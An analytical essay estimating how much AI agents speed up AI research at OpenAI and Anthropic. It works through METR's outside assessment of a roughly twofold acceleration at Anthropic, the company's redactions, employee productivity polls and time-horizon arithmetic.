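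Success rates also depend on which tasks people delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and researchers hand over 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. The overall rate is 78%. Six months later the agents succeed at 95% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones, so researchers give them 40 easy tasks and 60 hard ones. The overall rate falls to 65%, although the agents have improved at both kinds of task. Something like this may be happening at OpenAI, where researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length removes only some of the effect, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

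In the company's staff survey, the median respondent would trade 30% of their team's computing power for three months of coding agents. This gives another way to estimate the agents' value. Suppose research effort is $K^{1/2}L^{1/2}$, where $K$ is computing power and $L$ is labour, so the two have equal weight and can partly replace each other. A team with 70% of its computing power then keeps $\sqrt{0.7}$, or 84%, of its effort. If agents exactly make up for the loss, they multiply the team's effort by 1/0.84, or about 1.2. Giving computing power two-thirds of the weight raises this to 1.27.

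A gain of 20–27% is worth having, but it is far smaller than one would expect from the agent hours. The estimate depends on answers to a hypothetical question that few people have practice in answering, and the formula may be wrong. Still, people have to compare agents with something else they want to answer this question, which they don't have to do when asked simply about productivity.

People also still make the important choices at OpenAI, and they came up with the central pre-training ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a method. The agents mostly speed up the work between these decisions.

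### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic uses its R&D Automation Index to estimate how much of its research Claude leads under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings behind the index.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that automation will plausibly be close to complete by the end of that year. The result depends on the choice of curve. A straight line through the February and August values reaches about 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same two values, starting from 1%, passes 90% by then. Either curve could also flatten if the remaining work is harder to automate, and the spread in OpenAI's success rates is some reason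 to expect that it is.

A share of this kind can also rise without people handing over any of their existing work. Suppose people lead all 100 of a laboratory's projects. Agents then make small projects so easy that the staff start another 35 and let agents lead them. Agents now lead 26% of the projects, but people still lead the original 100. The laboratory gets 35% more done if the new projects are as valuable as the old ones, and a smaller gain if they are less valuable.

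### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these figures measures how fast the models are improving. The best evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people. The METR staff took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

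They interviewed about fifteen staff and examined records of training, computing power, headcount and agent use. They also saw test scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. In a few cases, the company withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

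The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on analysts' choices, such as where the faster trend begins. In spring 2026, Anthropic estimated that growth had sped up by a factor of 1.86 with the break placed at Claude Opus 4.5, and by 4.28 with it placed one model later, at Opus 4.6. The later break gave a higher estimate because the second trend then began just before a large jump and included very few models.

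Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1, which is hardly any, to 2.9, depending on which of the alternatives it tried is used. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The team reached this view despite internal disagreement. It had expected a marked acceleration to be hard to achieve, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing computing power.

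The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. A technical report on an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that scores jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace. The later models make that explanation less convincing because their scores kept climbing steeply after the jump. But outsiders can't test those models.

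### Computing power and other causes

Anthropic has improved its models by training them with more computing power, but growth in computing power doesn't by itself explain an acceleration. If computing power triples every year and each tripling adds the same number of points, scores rise at a steady pace. For scores to rise faster, computing power has to grow by a larger factor each year than it did before.

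Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the public index rises by about 6.5 points when effective computing power grows 2.7-fold. For training computing power to explain a speedup from 15 points a year to 28.5, its yearly growth factor would have to be about eight times as large as before. A company that had been tripling it each year would have had to start multiplying it by 24. METR had Anthropic's figures for many areas, and is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration.

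This leaves better methods, better data and more efficient use of chips, any of which could come from people. METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI contributes 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI the pace would have been about 1.18 times the old one, so AI makes Anthropic's progress roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

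METR thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration when it began in late 2025. Progress can nearly double in speed without much help from agents, as an earlier episode shows. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, when coding tools were still mostly autocomplete and chatbots. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

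Anthropic may have been slower than its rivals to benefit from that change. METR lists the company's unusually low growth rate between 2023 and 2025 as a reason its estimate could be too high. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores are too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from that error.

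The index also consists of tasks that a program can easily check, on which models improve fastest. Suppose models now improve twice as fast on checkable tasks and no faster on anything else. AECI would show the rate of improvement doubling, but a laboratory that needs both kinds of work would get less than twice the benefit. METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader, less well-specified work. It also says it may have underestimated the change, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have risen again recently and that AECI has sometimes understated growth in the models' practical effects.

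### What Anthropic withheld

Readers can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose which ones depended on missing material, but it admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even with all the evidence, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

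Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would harm the company commercially and help others go faster. His concern is reasonable, since a list of the methods that doubled a laboratory's pace would be very useful to its competitors. But the redactions also prevent outsiders from judging whether those methods came from Claude or from people.

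Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. In August it acknowledged that AI had significantly increased research speed, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

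According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

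McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the following weeks, including where it stands against that policy. The analysis would be more useful if it separated the contributions of AI, staff and computing power instead of giving another overall figure.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees give a much higher estimate than METR does. In informal Slack polls, those who used the company's best internal model in October said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that figure.

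If people were 12 times as productive at their whole job, including meetings and thinking, they would do twelve hours' worth of work every hour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applied this definition to an earlier claim of a fourfold gain and found even that very unlikely. By Amdahl's law, a twelvefold speed-up requires a tool to eliminate at least 92% of the time the old work took. Everything the tool doesn't speed up, such as reading, arguing and deciding what to do next, would have to fit into the other 8%. People who answer a quick poll are probably thinking of the tasks they use Claude for, or counting work they would never have done without it.

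Surveys elsewhere produce lower figures. Respondents to a spring survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work as of March 2026, compared with multiplying it by 1.3 a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in METR's first trial had believed they were faster when they were slower. METR treats the Slack polls as very weak evidence.

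Even so, individuals can gain a lot while the company gains much less, because adding labour to a fixed number of chips gives diminishing returns. With labour and computing power weighted equally, twelve times the labour raises research effort 1.8-fold if the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and 3.5-fold if it is 1.

Research effort also accounts for only part of the rise in AECI. Suppose half of the earlier progress came from research and half from growth in computing power for training, which didn't speed up. For total progress to run 1.9 times as fast, the research half must run 2.8 times as fast, because the average of 1 and 2.8 is 1.9. Twelve times the labour would achieve that at an elasticity of about 0.8. This example removes the apparent contradiction, but it doesn't confirm the employees' estimate, because the shares are invented and several other combinations give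 the same result. It does suggest that doubling the pace requires well over twice the labour unless something else improves too.

### Paying for the extra progress

Another objection is that Anthropic may simply be putting more resources into its research. A laboratory could double its pace without getting more progress from each dollar if it increased its staff, its chips for experiments and its spending on agents faster than before.

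METR's finding about computing power covers only training, so it answers only part of this. A laboratory could keep its computing power for training on the previous trend and still give researchers many more chips for experiments. METR had headcount data, and its estimate that AI causes most of the acceleration presumably accounts for hiring, but readers can't see how.

Agents are also an input that costs money. At $600 a day, OpenAI's median researcher would use about $138,000 worth of model output in a year of 230 working days. Someone at $7,000 a day would use $1.6 million. OpenAI pays less for this output than its customers do, but the chips that run these agents could be used for other work.

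If agents supply the additional labour, they are causing the acceleration in AI progress, whatever that labour costs. The cost affects how long the acceleration can last. A laboratory that needs three times as much agent time every year to keep up the new pace will eventually run short of money or chips, whereas one whose agents become more capable at the same cost can keep going. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or ideas would stop further progress within the next twelve months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the possible shortages changed several times as it received more information.

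### Short tasks and fast progress

Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon for real work, the length of task that AI assistants complete successfully 80% of the time, at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons this short seem hard to reconcile with a doubled pace of work.

OpenAI's two success rates show where a figure like 16 minutes comes from. In METR's model of time horizons, the logarithm of the odds of success falls by a fixed amount with each doubling of a task's length. The middle of the range from two to four hours is about 2.8 hours (on a scale of doublings), and the middle of the next range is twice that. Going from 46% success to 35% lowers the logarithm of the odds by

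$$\ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 0.46.$$

At that rate, agents succeed half the time on tasks of about 2.2 hours. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so reaching it requires halving the task length three times, to about 16 minutes.

The same data give a horizon of over two hours at 50% success but only 16 minutes at 80%. The gap is wide because success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, which also makes length a poor guide to which tasks an agent will fail. The 16-minute figure is also an extrapolation, because the tasks in the data were all at least seven times as long.

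An agent doesn't need to succeed 80% of the time to be useful. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and describing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. The agent succeeds 46% of the time, and when it fails, the researcher does the task from scratch. The expected time is

$$0.5 + 0.54 \times 3 \approx 2.1 \text{ hours},$$

so the work goes about 1.4 times as fast. At 80% success it would take 1.1 hours and go 2.7 times as fast. The lower success rate costs the researcher much of the possible gain, but not all of it. If checking took an hour and a half, however, the expected time would be 3.1 hours and the agent would be a slight hindrance. The benefit depends on noticing failures cheaply, which is much easier for a crashed training job than for a misleading experiment.

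Real use is probably better than this example in one respect, because researchers don't have to start again when an agent gets stuck. They can correct it and let it continue, as they did in more than half of OpenAI's successful longer tasks. They can also start several agents and do something else while the agents work.

A laboratory can speed up considerably while still needing people throughout its work. If half of its work becomes four times as fast, the laboratory as a whole becomes 1.6 times as fast, which is about what METR's estimates imply for AI's contribution at Anthropic. Staff there told METR that the help comes mainly from AI assisting people, not from agents working on their own, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish summarizes the findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

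Naam's figures and METR's also come from different companies. Google and OpenAI have released success rates on real tasks but no outside estimate of how much faster their models are improving. METR has estimated the pace at Anthropic, where the newest models are internal. If METR could measure both the agents' success rates and the pace of improvement in the same laboratory over the same months, it could check whether the pace rises with the success rates or with something else, such as a new training method that people invented.
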